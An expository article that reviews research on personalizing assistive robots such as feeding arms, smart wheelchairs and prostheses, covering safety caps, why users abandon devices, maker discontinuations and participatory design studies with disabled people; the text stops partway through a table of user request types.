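# Personalizing assistive robots to users with disabilities without eroding safety

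## What assistive robots do and who decides how they behave

Assistive robots help disabled or older people with everyday tasks such as eating, dressing, getting around the house, picking a phone up off the floor or remembering to take a pill. The user is the person the robot helps, even if someone else bought it or set it up. A caregiver is anyone who helps the user, such as a relative, paid assistant, nurse or therapist.

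Engineers usually divide assistive robots into two kinds. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024), a review of 87 papers, defines a physically assistive robot as one that helps through physical interaction. It feeds the user, fetches things or steadies someone who is walking. A socially assistive robot helps through social interaction, by talking, reminding, encouraging or keeping company. Most of the research on physical help has gone into navigation, feeding, and picking things up and putting them down.

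### The main machines

A wheelchair-mounted arm is a jointed robotic arm with a gripper, mounted on the user's powered wheelchair. Researchers often use Kinova's JACO arm. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) cites work in which disabled people fed themselves with a manually controlled JACO. Because the arm travels with the chair, it can help with many tasks, but only those within its reach.

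A typical commercial feeding robot is a single-purpose machine that stands on the table, scoops food from a dish and lifts it towards the user's mouth when the user presses a switch. Several companies have sold such machines, and most have stopped. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, list two still on sale, Obi at about $8,625 and Neater Eater at about $6,500. They suggest that the others may have failed because their fixed, pre-programmed motions dropped food or strained users' necks. Research versions add cameras and force sensors to a general-purpose arm and cost around $50,000. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that evaluations outside the laboratory have been encouraging on safety and comfort, but that cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain obstacles. The number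 of possible users is uncertain. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues cite 1.8 million Americans who needed help with eating in 2010, and *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on the timing of bites, gives about 3.5 million.

A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled base. Unlike a table-mounted arm, it can cross a room to fetch a glass. Some researchers have also used one to feed people.

Smart wheelchairs are powered wheelchairs with sensors and software that help the user steer and avoid obstacles. Some can drive themselves, but their sensors detect only part of the surroundings and their software sometimes handles obstacles badly. *CoNav Chair* (2025) points out that users may therefore feel unsafe and be reluctant to hand over the steering. The chair in that paper uses shared control, which combines the user's commands with the robot's so that the user can partly override the automatic navigation.

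Socially assistive robots include Paro, a robotic seal that keeps people with dementia company, and machines that remind patients to take medicine or coach them through exercises. They can do harm without touching anyone, for instance by taking over decisions the user could have made. Harm from physically assistive robots is easier to see. A feeding robot that fails can cause choking or cuts, and a navigation failure can cause a collision or a fall.

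None of these machines suits every user without adjustment. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, built a feeding arm with two community researchers, disabled people who worked on the project as partners and co-authors. One has multiple sclerosis and likes to lean forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and can barely move their head, so the robot has to place the food inside the mouth. An arm that stopped a few centimetres short would suit the first, but the second could not eat from it. Their preferences also differ. When they eat with others, the first wants the arm to retract after each bite so that it doesn't block the view of a companion. The second wants to signal for food by holding the mouth open for a long time, because ordinary talk would set off a detector that looked for any open mouth.

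### Customization, adaptation and personalization

Researchers do not agree on what to call the different ways of fitting a robot to a person. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms by who starts a change in the robot's behaviour, how the change comes about, and how far it extends.

Customization is a change that the user specifies. For example, the user picks a voice from a menu or sets how often the robot sends reminders. The menu offers a fixed set of options, and each setting stays the same until the user changes it. This is the most transparent of the three, since the user knows what changed and why. But it also requires the user to do the work, and people who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge can lose out.

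In adaptation, the robot itself changes its behavior in response to its surroundings, for example by turning to face whoever is speaking. It needs no record of who that person is, and it may work from rules or from data about people in general. A robot that fits an average user may therefore not suit any individual user, especially someone with an unusual impairment.

In personalization, in the narrow sense Andriella and colleagues give the word, the robot also initiates the change, but its software builds a model of one person's preferences, habits or abilities and updates it over time. For example, an assistive robot might learn an older person's daily routine and reschedule its reminders to match.

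A feeding arm could do all three just by changing its speed. The user might set the speed in a menu (customization). The arm might slow down whenever it detects a face closer than expected (adaptation). Or, after a month of meals, it might have learned that this user likes a slow breakfast and a quick lunch (personalization). The three could feel identical to the person eating, but they differ in whether the user chose the speed, whether the user knows about it, and what the user would have to do to change it back.

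Andriella and colleagues treat the three as regions on a continuum rather than a strict taxonomy, which seems right because real systems combine features of more than one. In *FEAST*, a user can ask for a change in ordinary language, and a large language model turns the request into an edit to the robot's program. The user starts the change, as in customization, but software interprets what the user meant. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak instead use "adaptation" for the whole range and note that the literature also calls it personalization or customization.

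From here on, personalization means fitting a robot's behaviour to one person, whether through that person's settings or through learning about them. Behaviours the user chose are distinguished from those the robot inferred where the difference matters.

### Robot autonomy and self-determination

"Autonomy" is a worse word than any of these, because roboticists and ethicists both rely on it and mean different things.

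Robot autonomy is how much a robot decides and does without the user's command. The 2024 review adopts a common way of describing it from earlier work by Beer and colleagues, which splits a task into sensing, planning and acting and identifies who does each. When a user points at a piece of broccoli on a screen and the robot arm spears it and brings it over, the user has done part of the planning and the robot has done the acting. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* argues that the field has mostly reduced autonomy to a single scale of human involvement, and that researchers with different ideas of autonomy can reach different conclusions from the same finding. For example, if people hesitate to deal with a robot, a researcher who equates autonomy with the user's loss of control will blame that loss, while one who equates it with intelligence may decide that the robot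 seemed threateningly clever.

Self-determination is the user's power to decide about their own life. Philosophers usually call this autonomy too. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, traces it to the idea of self-rule and adds several conditions. The person needs certain skills, such as being able to reflect on what they value, and a decent range of options. Their values have to be their own and not the product of manipulation. Other people owe this capacity respect, which normally means asking for consent, but they owe no such respect to a robot such as a feeding arm.

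Formosa argues that a robot that does more for people can leave them with more self-determination, because it can help them reach ends they value and could not otherwise reach. He therefore rejects the idea that every decision the robot takes is one the user has lost. He does grant that handing over significant choices reduces a person's autonomy, so it matters which choices are significant. His subject is sophisticated social robots, but the same reasoning applies fairly easily to feeding arms. Many people care what food is on the fork, while few care which path it takes through the air as long as it arrives safely. Consistent with this, the studies that Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak reviewed found that users of feeding robots often want to choose the next bite, some want to control when it comes, and users want to be able to stop the robot at any time.

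Formosa also describes three arrangements that help classify a particular design. A robot may offer options and wait until a human picks one, offer options and go ahead if the human stays silent, or act without allowing any human input. The difference between the first two matters a lot for a user whose speech is slow or whose hands are unreliable, because silence may only mean that the user hasn't managed to answer yet.

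### Preferences and fixed safety limits

A preference is something the user may have either way, such as ketchup or no ketchup. A fixed safety limit is a bound on the robot's behaviour, such as a maximum force, that no one in the home can change through its settings. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty: "An over-constrained robot cannot adapt; an under-constrained robot can be dangerous." In the paper's approach, engineers write constraints that always hold, such as that the arm must not collide with anything, and the robot learns the user's tastes only among the behaviours those constraints permit. For example, it learns how much of the user's view the arm may block.

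Some settings involve both preference and safety, and the clearest example is speed near the face. *Lessons Learned* describes a feeding arm that lets users set how fast it moves near the mouth and how far from the mouth it stops. The arm also aborts its motion if it meets more than 1 newton of force (roughly the weight of a small apple) while approaching the face. A monitoring program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm halts if half a second passes without an all-clear. Engineers can configure the force thresholds in the software, but the paper doesn't list them among the settings for users, so for users they are effectively fixed.

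Because the rule takes half a second to halt the arm, speed cannot be left entirely to the user's preference. If the all-clear messages stop, an arm moving at 5 centimetres per second can travel about 2.5 centimetres before the rule halts it. At 20 centimetres per second it can travel 10, which is more than enough to hit a face it was supposed to stop in front of. The force threshold helps, but only once the fork is touching something. A maker therefore has good reason to cap the speed, though the user can still choose a speed below the cap.

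### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. Helen has a high spinal cord injury and eats with a feeding arm mounted on her wheelchair. She thinks clearly and chews and swallows normally. The arm covers the last 30 centimetres to her mouth at 5 centimetres per second. She finds the 6-second wait tedious and, in company, slightly humiliating, so she wants the speed raised to 10 centimetres per second. Her husband Martin, who helps at most meals, once saw her choke and wants it cut to 2.5. The maker has capped the speed near the face at 10 centimetres per second and the force at 1 newton, and neither Helen nor Martin can raise either limit.

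Over a meal of 30 bites, Helen's and Martin's settings differ by four and a half minutes. That is long enough to matter, but the disagreement is probably not about time.

Some of the disagreement disappears once the arm's speed is separated from the pace of the meal. Martin is afraid of choking, which has more to do with how big the next bite is and how soon it arrives than with how fast the fork crosses the last 30 centimetres. If the arm waits for Helen's signal before each approach, it can move quickly while she eats slowly. A single "speed" slider would have hidden this distinction from both of them. *WAFFLE* cites earlier research in which users valued having several ways to trigger a bite and being able to adjust the timing, so separate controls for speed and pace would make sense for other reasons too.

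The maker's caps guard against the fork hitting or pressing on the face, but a diner can still choke on a piece of chicken delivered gently and on time. Sellers tend to deal with that hazard by saying who should use the product. Numotion's page *obi the first dining robot of its time* specifies that diners should be able to chew and swallow without assistance. Helen meets that condition. If a therapist found next year that her swallowing had got worse, Martin's worry would be more justified, and it is not obvious whether he, the therapist or Helen should then change the setting.

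It also matters who can reach the menu. If Martin sets up the arm each evening on his own phone, he can lower the speed without telling Helen, and she may notice only that dinner takes longer. A password would keep him out, but it might also keep him from helping when she is ill and wants him to. If the arm learned its speed from corrections, it would be harder to tell whose preference it was following. If Helen kept nudging the speed up and Martin kept nudging it down, the arm might settle near 5 centimetres per second, which neither of them chose, and record that as Helen's preference.

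The maker capped the arm's speed at 10 centimetres per second for everyone who might buy it, including people who cannot turn their heads away. It set that cap without having met Helen, who may be able to manage 15 safely. Letting her prove it would mean giving someone in the home, or a visitor, the power to raise a limit that exists partly because people in homes make mistakes.

At least three parties could decide how fast the fork moves, and each has something the others lack. Helen is the one being fed, and she may stop using the arm if it is too slow. Martin is in the room when something goes wrong, and the maker knows, or ought to know, how the arm fails. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak looked for guidance on who should do the adapting for a given robot, user and setting, and found none.

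## Surveys of why people stop using assistive devices

If Helen found her feeding arm too slow, she could stop using it. Researchers call it abandonment when someone obtains an assistive device and then stops using it. They have studied it for more than thirty years, mostly by asking people about wheelchairs, walkers, hearing aids and artificial limbs. Few of those people owned anything like a robot arm, but their answers are still relevant to who should be able to change a robot's behaviour, because many of them gave up devices that never fitted or that stopped fitting.

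### The 1993 survey

Phillips and Zhao (1993), in *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and they were most likely to stop using a device in the first year or after five years. Abandonment was more common when nobody had considered the user's opinion in selecting the device, when the device had been easy to get, when it performed poorly, or when the user's needs or priorities had changed. According to Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, changed needs had the strongest association of the four.

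Unlike the other factors, easy procurement has no obvious remedy, since nobody would propose making devices harder to get. It probably matters because easily obtained devices are less often checked for whether they suit the user. A hospital can give a patient a walking frame at discharge without anyone checking whether the patient wants it or whether it fits through the bathroom door, whereas someone who has spent a year arguing with an insurer for a device has usually decided that they want it.

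That is a guess, and the survey can't confirm it or any causal reading of the other factors, because respondents were recalling decisions whose outcome they already knew. Someone who stopped using their wheelchair may well remember that the therapist never listened, but might have remembered the same brisk appointment as helpful if they had loved the wheelchair.

Even if people remembered perfectly, a survey could credit consultation with an effect that came from something else. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that two clinics each supply devices to 100 people, and that asking clients what they want makes no difference to abandonment at either clinic. The first clinic asks 80 of its clients and visits all 100 a month later to adjust the device, and 20% give up. The second asks only 20 and never follows up, and 40% give up. When the two clinics are pooled, 24 of the 100 consulted clients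 have given up, against 36 of the 100 who weren't consulted. Consultation appears to cut abandonment by a third, although the home visits may explain the whole difference.

To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly choose which users the therapist consults, or at least record what happened at the appointment before anyone knew how long the device would stay in use. A retrospective survey can still estimate how common abandonment is, roughly when it happens and what people believe went wrong. Users' reports of changed needs are perhaps the easiest of the four factors to trust, since people generally know whether their condition has got worse or their job has changed.

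Petrie and colleagues built two apps to catch problems with mobility aids as they happened. The first asks users on their phones, seven times a day, what they are doing and whether the device is giving trouble. The second lets them report a problem on the spot. The apps had only been piloted when the paper was written, and some phones delayed or dropped the prompts to save battery. A robot could log its own use without interrupting anyone, but somebody would have to decide whether a caregiver or the manufacturer may read the log.

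### Artificial arms

Artificial arms are the closest well-studied device to a robot arm. Some are body-powered, and the wearer moves them with a cable and shoulder harness. Others are myoelectric, and a motor moves the hand in response to electrical signals that sensors on the skin detect from the remaining muscles. Biddiss and Chau reviewed 25 years of research in 2007 and found mean rejection rates among adults of 26% for body-powered devices and 23% for electric ones. Among children, the rates were 45% and 35%.

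A more recent survey gives more detail about the reasons. Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues (2019), in *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, interviewed 808 American veterans by telephone. Of the 776 who had lost one arm, half had at some point stopped using a prosthesis, but only a third had used one in the past and used none now. At least 125 of the 379 who had given up a device were therefore wearing a different one. An abandonment figure can include many people who replaced one device with another.

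The veterans who had lost one arm mostly complained about lack of function, fuss, poor fit or discomfort, and weight. Half of those who had given up a myoelectric arm said it was broken or unreliable, compared with 30% of those who had given up a body-powered one. Complaints about fuss, weight and lack of function were also more common with motorized arms than with body-powered ones. These results should be read with caution because fewer than half of the eligible veterans took part, nearly all participants were men, and they had lost the limb an average of 31 years earlier.

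People with no good alternative were more likely to keep using their device. Of the 32 veterans who had lost both arms, 91% used a prosthesis, compared with 60% of those who had lost one. Someone with a sound arm can often manage without a prosthesis. Most people who need a feeding robot cannot feed themselves without it, so rejection rates for prostheses may exaggerate how readily they would give up the robot. However, many have a caregiver who can feed them faster than the robot does.

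Fricano, Viva and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Upper limb prostheses*, a narrative review, that the last decade's engineering advances have not substantially changed how often people reject their devices. They cite studies in which hands with several motorized grips did no better on standard dexterity tests than hands with one, although users were more satisfied with the multi-grip hands after six months or more. Resnik and colleagues cite some evidence of a decline, from an earlier survey in which veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had rejected prostheses at a rate of 22%, against 30% for Vietnam veterans. But the younger group also had newer rehabilitation services and far fewer years in which to give up their prostheses. The studies in Fricano, Viva and colleagues' review are mostly small and uncontrolled, often with fewer than 30 participants, so they support little more than the claim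 that rejection rates are not clearly lower than before.

According to the review, the socket that holds a myoelectric arm has to be comfortable all day while pressing the sensors firmly against the skin. In one comparison, a socket designed to slip less gave users better control, but they found it less comfortable and needed extra fitting visits. Some designers have therefore let wearers adjust how hard the sensors press, with encouraging early results. Wearers can then choose a little more comfort for a long dinner and a little more control for cooking, which no single factory setting could provide.

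Resnik, Borgia and Acluche (2017), in *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, studied a prosthetic arm that is closer still to an assistive robot. The DEKA Arm has a powered wrist and six powered grips, and versions for higher amputations add a powered elbow or shoulder. Wearers control it mainly with motion sensors on their feet. Participants trained with it in a laboratory, and those the staff judged ready could then use it at home for up to 12 weeks. Of everyone who began the study, 57% did not finish.

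Eighteen people completed the home trial. Sixteen of them had wanted a DEKA Arm at the end of the laboratory phase, and 12 still did after using it at home. With so few people the drop could be chance (p = 0.13), but a drop would also be expected if some of a device's drawbacks do not appear in a laboratory. Of the 16 who already used a prosthesis, 14 preferred how the DEKA Arm worked, but 14 preferred the weight of their own prosthesis. The investigators treat withdrawal from the study as a proxy for abandonment, though only a rough one, since the staff could also decide that someone should not take the arm home. Two-thirds of those who withdrew gave at least one reason related to the arm.

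### Recovery and the end of access

A count of unused devices includes some that did their job. In *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, Ro, An and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in South Korea about every device they had used since their stroke, which had happened nearly 14 years earlier on average. All nine who had used a standing frame, which supports a person upright, had stopped using it, as had all five who had used a walker and eight of the ten who had used a manual wheelchair. In a simple tally, these would count as 22 abandoned devices.

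The five people who had used walkers stopped because their walking had improved, as intended. The standing frames are harder to classify. They belonged to the hospital, so people lost access to them on discharge. Some no longer needed one, others thought it too expensive or too bulky for the home, and one person still needed a frame but could not get it. Ro and colleagues would use "discontinuation" when the need has ended and "abandonment" when there is a mismatch between the device and the person or their surroundings. The distinction is sensible, but they cannot apply it cleanly because their records often list several reasons together.

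Caregivers also joined the interviews, and when their answers differed from the user's, the interviewers resolved the difference during the interview and recorded one joint answer. This is a reasonable way to correct for faulty memory in a study of device histories, but it also removes the disagreements that matter most when a user and a caregiver both have views about a robot's settings.

Recovery may account for a large share of non-use in some groups. Ro and colleagues cite a follow-up of 47 adults who left a rehabilitation unit with 128 devices between them. After three months they were still using 86. Improved function explained about half of the non-use, so the proportion of devices that had failed their users was nearer 16% than 33%. Recovery probably matters less among people who need robot arms, because ability usually stays fairly stable after the early phase of a spinal cord injury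 and declines in muscular dystrophy. A robot is therefore more likely to need to do more over time than to become unnecessary.

Other devices in the Korean study went unused because the user's body changed and they no longer fit. Four of the six people with ankle-foot orthoses, braces that hold the foot in position, had stopped wearing them for various reasons, including that the foot kept changing shape. Both users of custom corrective shoes gave them up because the shoes quickly lost their shape. Public funding in South Korea pays for each type of device once in a fixed period, such as five years for a manual wheelchair and six for a powered one. Participants objected that bodies change at different speeds and that the funding for remaking a brace was too small.

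In an Italian survey that Ro and colleagues cite, 17.9% of 749 users had abandoned their device within seven months, and 40% of those said they had never used it at all. A robot that learns from its user's habits can't help people who never start using it.

### How much consultation helps

Later writers often repeat the 1993 finding that people abandon devices when nobody has asked their opinion. *The impact of consumer involvement on satisfaction* (Martin, Martin and colleagues, 2010) examined this more directly, using a web survey of 145 people reached through disability forums and independent living centres. Respondents who felt well informed about a device were clearly more satisfied with it, but the link between feeling informed and keeping the device was modest. People who had no part in the decision before purchase gave up their devices somewhat more often, but only in some categories,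 some of which contained few people.

The effect on satisfaction of feeling that nobody had assessed one's needs had a p-value just under 0.07, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The main regression also implies about 292 observations from 145 respondents, which suggests that people typically reported on two devices each, and two answers from the same person are not independent evidence.

A prospective study that Ro and colleagues describe points in a similar direction. It followed people after discharge from hospital to see whether they used the aids that occupational therapists had recommended. Having had a choice was strongly related to later use, but it dropped out of the final statistical model. The predictors that remained were what users thought of the device, whether they were anxious, and whether they could remember their training. Choice might still matter through those factors,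 for instance if people think better of a device they picked. But neither study is strong evidence that consultation at the time of purchase is the main influence on whether people keep using a device.

Both studies also concern which device a person gets, rather than whether they can adjust it afterwards. Helen could have chosen her arm after a respectful conversation about the options and still be unable to change its speed later.

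### How old the numbers are

In *From abandonment to adoption*, Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026) looked for abandonment figures on devices for blind people and people with low vision. They call the foundational literature "both limited and outdated". They cite Phillips and Zhao for an overall abandonment rate of around 29% in research from the 1980s and 1990s. Older estimates for optical aids range from 17% to 50%. A 2018 study found that people had abandoned 17% of the secondary aids, such as magnifiers and filters, that a low-vision clinic had given them three months earlier. There are very few figures for phone apps and other digital tools.

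Abandonment figures that look current can be old. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe a 78% abandonment rate for hearing aids as contemporary, but cite a 2005 edition of a book by Marcia Scherer. Petrie and colleagues give the same figure and cite the book's 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper. Hearing aids have changed a great deal since then, so the figure is not a sound basis for planning a robot.

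Surveys also define abandonment differently. Barak Ventura and colleagues count a person who replaces a device with a different type as having abandoned it, while Petrie and colleagues set aside cases of "good" abandonment, such as a blind person replacing a dedicated colour detector with a phone app. The same behaviour may therefore produce a 29% rate under one definition and a 17% rate under another.

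### When the maker stops

Companies give up on assistive devices too. Most of those that sold feeding robots have stopped, and Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Kiri-Spoon*, name four discontinued products: the Winsford Feeder, My Spoon, the Bestic Arm and Meal Buddy. They blame clumsy feeding and a lack of adaptability. Price and insurance could also have contributed, and a product's disappearance doesn't show how its existing users felt about it, since some may have been satisfied until they needed a spare part.

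Michael Straight, a former jockey paralysed from the chest down, walked in a motorized exoskeleton made by ReWalk Robotics, now called Lifeward. The Sun Journal reported in 2024 that he trained for more than a year and repeatedly failed the balance and strength tests before he could take it home in November 2015. He then used it two or three times a week for almost a decade and took more than half a million steps. In June 2024 the watch that controls the exoskeleton stopped working, and employees told him that the company no longer serviced machines more than five years old.

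Straight spent about three months asking for help and tried to find the part himself. After a local television station covered the story, the chief executive apologized and sent a replacement watch overnight. The chief executive explained that the five-year limit followed the period of use approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that this repair was minor and did not affect the machine's structure. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the company had applied a rule meant for worn-out joints to a faulty accessory. A researcher who telephoned Straight that August would have counted him as someone who had stopped using an assistive device after five years.

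Robots that depend on their maker's servers can fail all at once. Embodied designed Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children, particularly for those "with special social and emotional needs", according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Late in 2024, a funding round fell through and Embodied announced that it was closing. Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that the robot needed a constant connection to the company's cloud servers, so families could not have kept it working as it was.

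Embodied tried to limit the effect of the shutdown by releasing OpenMoxie, software that owners could run on their own computers. In its *OpenMoxie Release* letter, it warned them to update the robot before the servers closed, by January 30 at the latest. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release 'Moxie' Robots* quotes the company as promising that owners or "technically inclined individuals" could maintain the robot's basic functions, which helps households that include such a person.

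Even large companies drop assistive products. Barak Ventura and colleagues point out that Microsoft dropped Soundscape, a navigation app that blind users valued, and that Toyota spent nearly $300 million on a wearable aid and cancelled it before release. If a company discontinues a personalized robot, the user could lose more than the price of the machine. Someone who has spent two years teaching an arm how they like to eat has to start again with the next arm if only the maker's servers can read those settings.

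### Long-term use of robot arms

People are most likely to abandon assistive devices in the first year and after the fifth, so a study of robot abandonment would need to follow a fair number of users for years. There have been few users to study. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (2021) reports that only two manufacturers, Kinova and Exact Dynamics, had more than 100 assistive arms in use by disabled people, while industry had about two million robot arms. Obi has hundreds of users in the United States, according to *VoicePilot* (2024).

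The evidence on wheelchair-mounted arms is fairly encouraging. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) states that many people have successfully adopted Kinova's Jaco and get meaningful daily help from it. But it also notes that relatively few robot manipulators have gone into homes for repeated use, and describes some recent home studies as lasting several days.

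*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes one of the more detailed home studies. Henry Evans, who cannot speak and can barely move after a brain stem stroke, operated a robot at home for seven days with a head tracker and a single mouse button. He used it in 16 sessions for a total of about 22 and a half hours. Evans and his wife Jane, his main caregiver, had also helped to design the system. A week of use by an expert who helped design the robot's system can show that home use is possible, but not whether an ordinary buyer would still be using it months later.

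### From one-time setup to refitting

The most useful finding in this literature for personalization is that a device's fit does not last. Petrie and colleagues quote earlier work that calls it a myth that "a user's assistive technology requirements need to be assessed just once", and they add that people often abandon devices whose settings are hard to change. They also distinguish permanent changes in need, such as those caused by deteriorating sight, from temporary or fluctuating ones, such as those caused by a tremor that worsens until a doctor changes the medication. A therapist's visit every six months might keep up with permanent changes, but when a tremor is worse for an afternoon, the user or someone in the house has to be able to change the setting.

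The surveys therefore support continued refitting over a single setup on delivery day. Staying in touch with users also has some experimental support. Ro and colleagues cite trial evidence that extra training at home after discharge led older people with stroke to use their devices more and like them better. However, this evidence is about training people to use a device, not altering the device to suit them. More settings could also make things worse for some users, since many of the veterans gave up their prostheses because they were too much fuss. The surveys also record broad complaints such as "not suitable", whereas in design studies researchers ask disabled people exactly what they would change.

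None of these surveys tests whether people keep a personalized robot longer than a fixed one. A direct test would give everyone the same robotic arm, let half of them keep adjusting it, and freeze the other half's settings after the first fitting. It would also record why anyone stopped using the arm, with separate categories for people who recovered and people who could no longer get repairs. Barak Ventura and colleagues propose measuring continued use at 30, 90 and 365 days, which would cover the first peak in abandonment but miss the second.

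Suppose 30% of people with frozen settings stopped using their robot arm within a year, and personalization cut this to 20%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at 5% significance would take about 290 people in each group. Some makers may not have 580 users of the same arm.

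## Design studies carried out with disabled and older people

In design studies, researchers ask disabled and older people what would suit them, usually while the robot is unfinished and sometimes before it exists. This is generally called participatory design, in which developers work with users, or people who speak for them, throughout the design process. How much say users get varies a lot. Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* that some participants only criticize designs that researchers show them, while others help decide what the robot should do or join the design team for the whole project. In the most demanding version, community-based participatory research, academics and community members share power, credit and results at every stage, from the first ideas to publication.

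Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, report that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the relevant disability. They attribute this largely to practical obstacles. To spend two hours in a laboratory, a disabled participant may have to book a caregiver and a vehicle and reschedule meals and medication, while a student volunteer can often walk there.

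### How a participatory study works

In *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023) investigated what people who cannot feed themselves need from a robot when they eat with others. Their community researcher was Tyler Schrenk, who ran a non-profit that connected disabled people with assistive technology. An injury in 2012 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had taken part in the laboratory's studies since 2019.

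Most of the ten participants came through Schrenk's contacts. All had a permanent motor impairment and relied on someone else to feed them. They were 18 to 58 years old, eight were men, and none used a robot to eat.

The team then made nine one-minute speculative videos, which let people react to a robot's possible behavior before it exists as a product. An actor played a disabled diner at a family meal, on a date and at brunch with friends. The videos covered three unsettled design questions: how the user should ask for food, whether the robot should share food with other people, and where the arm should rest. They showed the robot both working as intended and making errors, such as mistaking a yawn for a request for food. Showing failures is useful because someone who has only watched a smooth demonstration has little reason to bring up an emergency stop.

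Schrenk led the interviews, which the team held by video call after consulting him about accessibility. Participants described how they currently ate with other people, then watched the videos and discussed them. The academics believe that the experience Schrenk shared with participants won their trust and led them to give answers they would not have given otherwise. This is plausible, but the team had no interviews without him for comparison.

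Researchers analyse interviews by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. One participant said that a caregiver holding up a fork made him rush to chew, and the team coded this as "pressure". Two researchers coded every recording separately and met ten times to compare results. Schrenk joined five of those meetings to help settle disagreements.

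He therefore had real power over the questions and how the answers were interpreted, but his time was limited. He averaged an hour a week from February 2022, or perhaps 35 hours by that October, while the team spent more than 70 hours on transcribing and coding alone. The academics presumably made many of the smaller decisions without him. When he or a participant was ill, they stopped work until the whole team could continue.

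Coding also leaves room for judgement. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* (Olatunji, Shim and colleagues, 2025), three coders practised on the same transcripts for seven rounds and ended with 80% agreement on average. They then divided the remaining transcripts among themselves, so a fair number of labels probably depended on who read the passage.

### Eating in company

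Most of Schrenk's interviewees preferred not to eat with other people. A caregiver at the table has to feed the person while also eating and talking, so the person has to keep interrupting to ask for a bite. One man sometimes ate almost nothing because he didn't want to interrupt the conversation. One woman has to eat slowly to avoid choking, so when she is out she stops early and eats again at home.

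Eating with others also changed which controls people wanted. They liked a button best because nobody else would notice it and little could go wrong. Opening the mouth is a common signal to a caregiver, but some participants felt awkward doing it in a restaurant, and others worried that the robot would mistake talking for a request. Voice commands seemed fine in a quiet room, but they might fail in a noisy one and would interrupt conversation. Participants were most uneasy about a robot that waits for a pause in the user's speech and then delivers food without being asked, because they would no longer control it. Nanavati and colleagues also cite earlier work in which users preferred a slower robot and a silent interface when they were with other people.

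Participants did not want the arm to wait in front of their faces, where it would be between them and their companions. Even a man who cannot turn his head and has to take food from the front wanted the arm to rest at the side and come round only for the final movement.

The team turned these findings into eight design principles: customization, control, inclusivity, subtlety, minimalism, reliability, interactivity with other people, and integration with the rest of the meal. The principles can conflict. An arm that waits at the side is more subtle, but it is less reliable if its camera has a worse view of the face from there. The team would resolve such conflicts with a user study, which would show which arrangement people prefer, but engineers would still have to measure how often the camera loses track of the face.

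In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira asked six disabled people to imagine robot-assisted meals in restaurants. Each participant spent 75 to 90 minutes describing a meal aloud to a program that turned their words into pictures. Each built a six-panel storyboard of a family dinner, a brunch or a business meal, then talked through nine moments in it, such as sharing a dish. The researchers analysed only the conversations, because image generators can add things the speaker never mentioned.

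These participants wanted the robot to do much more than feed them. They imagined it turning over a slippery menu, passing dishes, and getting a bank card out of a wallet. One wanted it to lift a glass for a toast, but only on the user's instruction. They wanted it to communicate very little, with a beep or a light before it moved. One suggested red, yellow and green lights to show what the arm was about to do.

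The same participant thought an aide should be able to correct the robot when it misunderstood, because an aide knows the person's history. This would let a caregiver interpret the user's wishes, which is a narrower power than overruling them. Another participant did not want the robot to know about users' disabilities, while a third wanted it to learn how small to cut the food. Both wishes can be met if the robot records the need without the reason, such as a preferred bite size without a diagnosis.

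Two of the six participants needed help only with tasks such as cutting food or drinking, so their views about being fed are partly guesses. The sample suits the study's aim of collecting detailed ideas about dining out rather than estimating how many people hold them.

### The 46 types of request behind FEAST

Before finishing the FEAST feeding robot, Jenamani and colleagues studied eating alone, in company and in front of the television. They recruited 19 people with conditions including cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury, and two community researchers brought the total to 21. The recruits were 20 to 62 years old and lived across the United States. Some had never tried a feeding robot. One had used a Winsford Feeder for more than 20 years, until their second one stopped working four months before the study.

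Participants received $30 for each 90-minute video call, and caregivers could join. The researchers showed short videos that they had filmed with the community researchers. In one sequence, the arm fed one person by stopping outside the mouth. Stopping there failed with a second person, who could barely move their neck, but placing the food inside that person's mouth worked. The researchers then asked participants what their own abilities would require of the robot. After other videos, they asked about participants' habits and where they usually ate.

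The answers yielded 46 types of request in seven categories.

| Category | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime tasks | 8 | Help with drinking, wiping the mouth, keeping food warm |
| Signals from user to robot | 7 | Button, voice, eye gaze, gestures the user defines |
| Signals from robot to user | 4 | Speech, beeps, an indicator light |
| Hardware | 4 | A smaller fork for a narrow mouth opening, tips that come off for cleaning |
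| Picking up food | 8 | Bite size, choosing each bite or letting the robot predict it |
| Bringing food to the mouth | 6 | How close the fork stops, how far it goes into the mouth |
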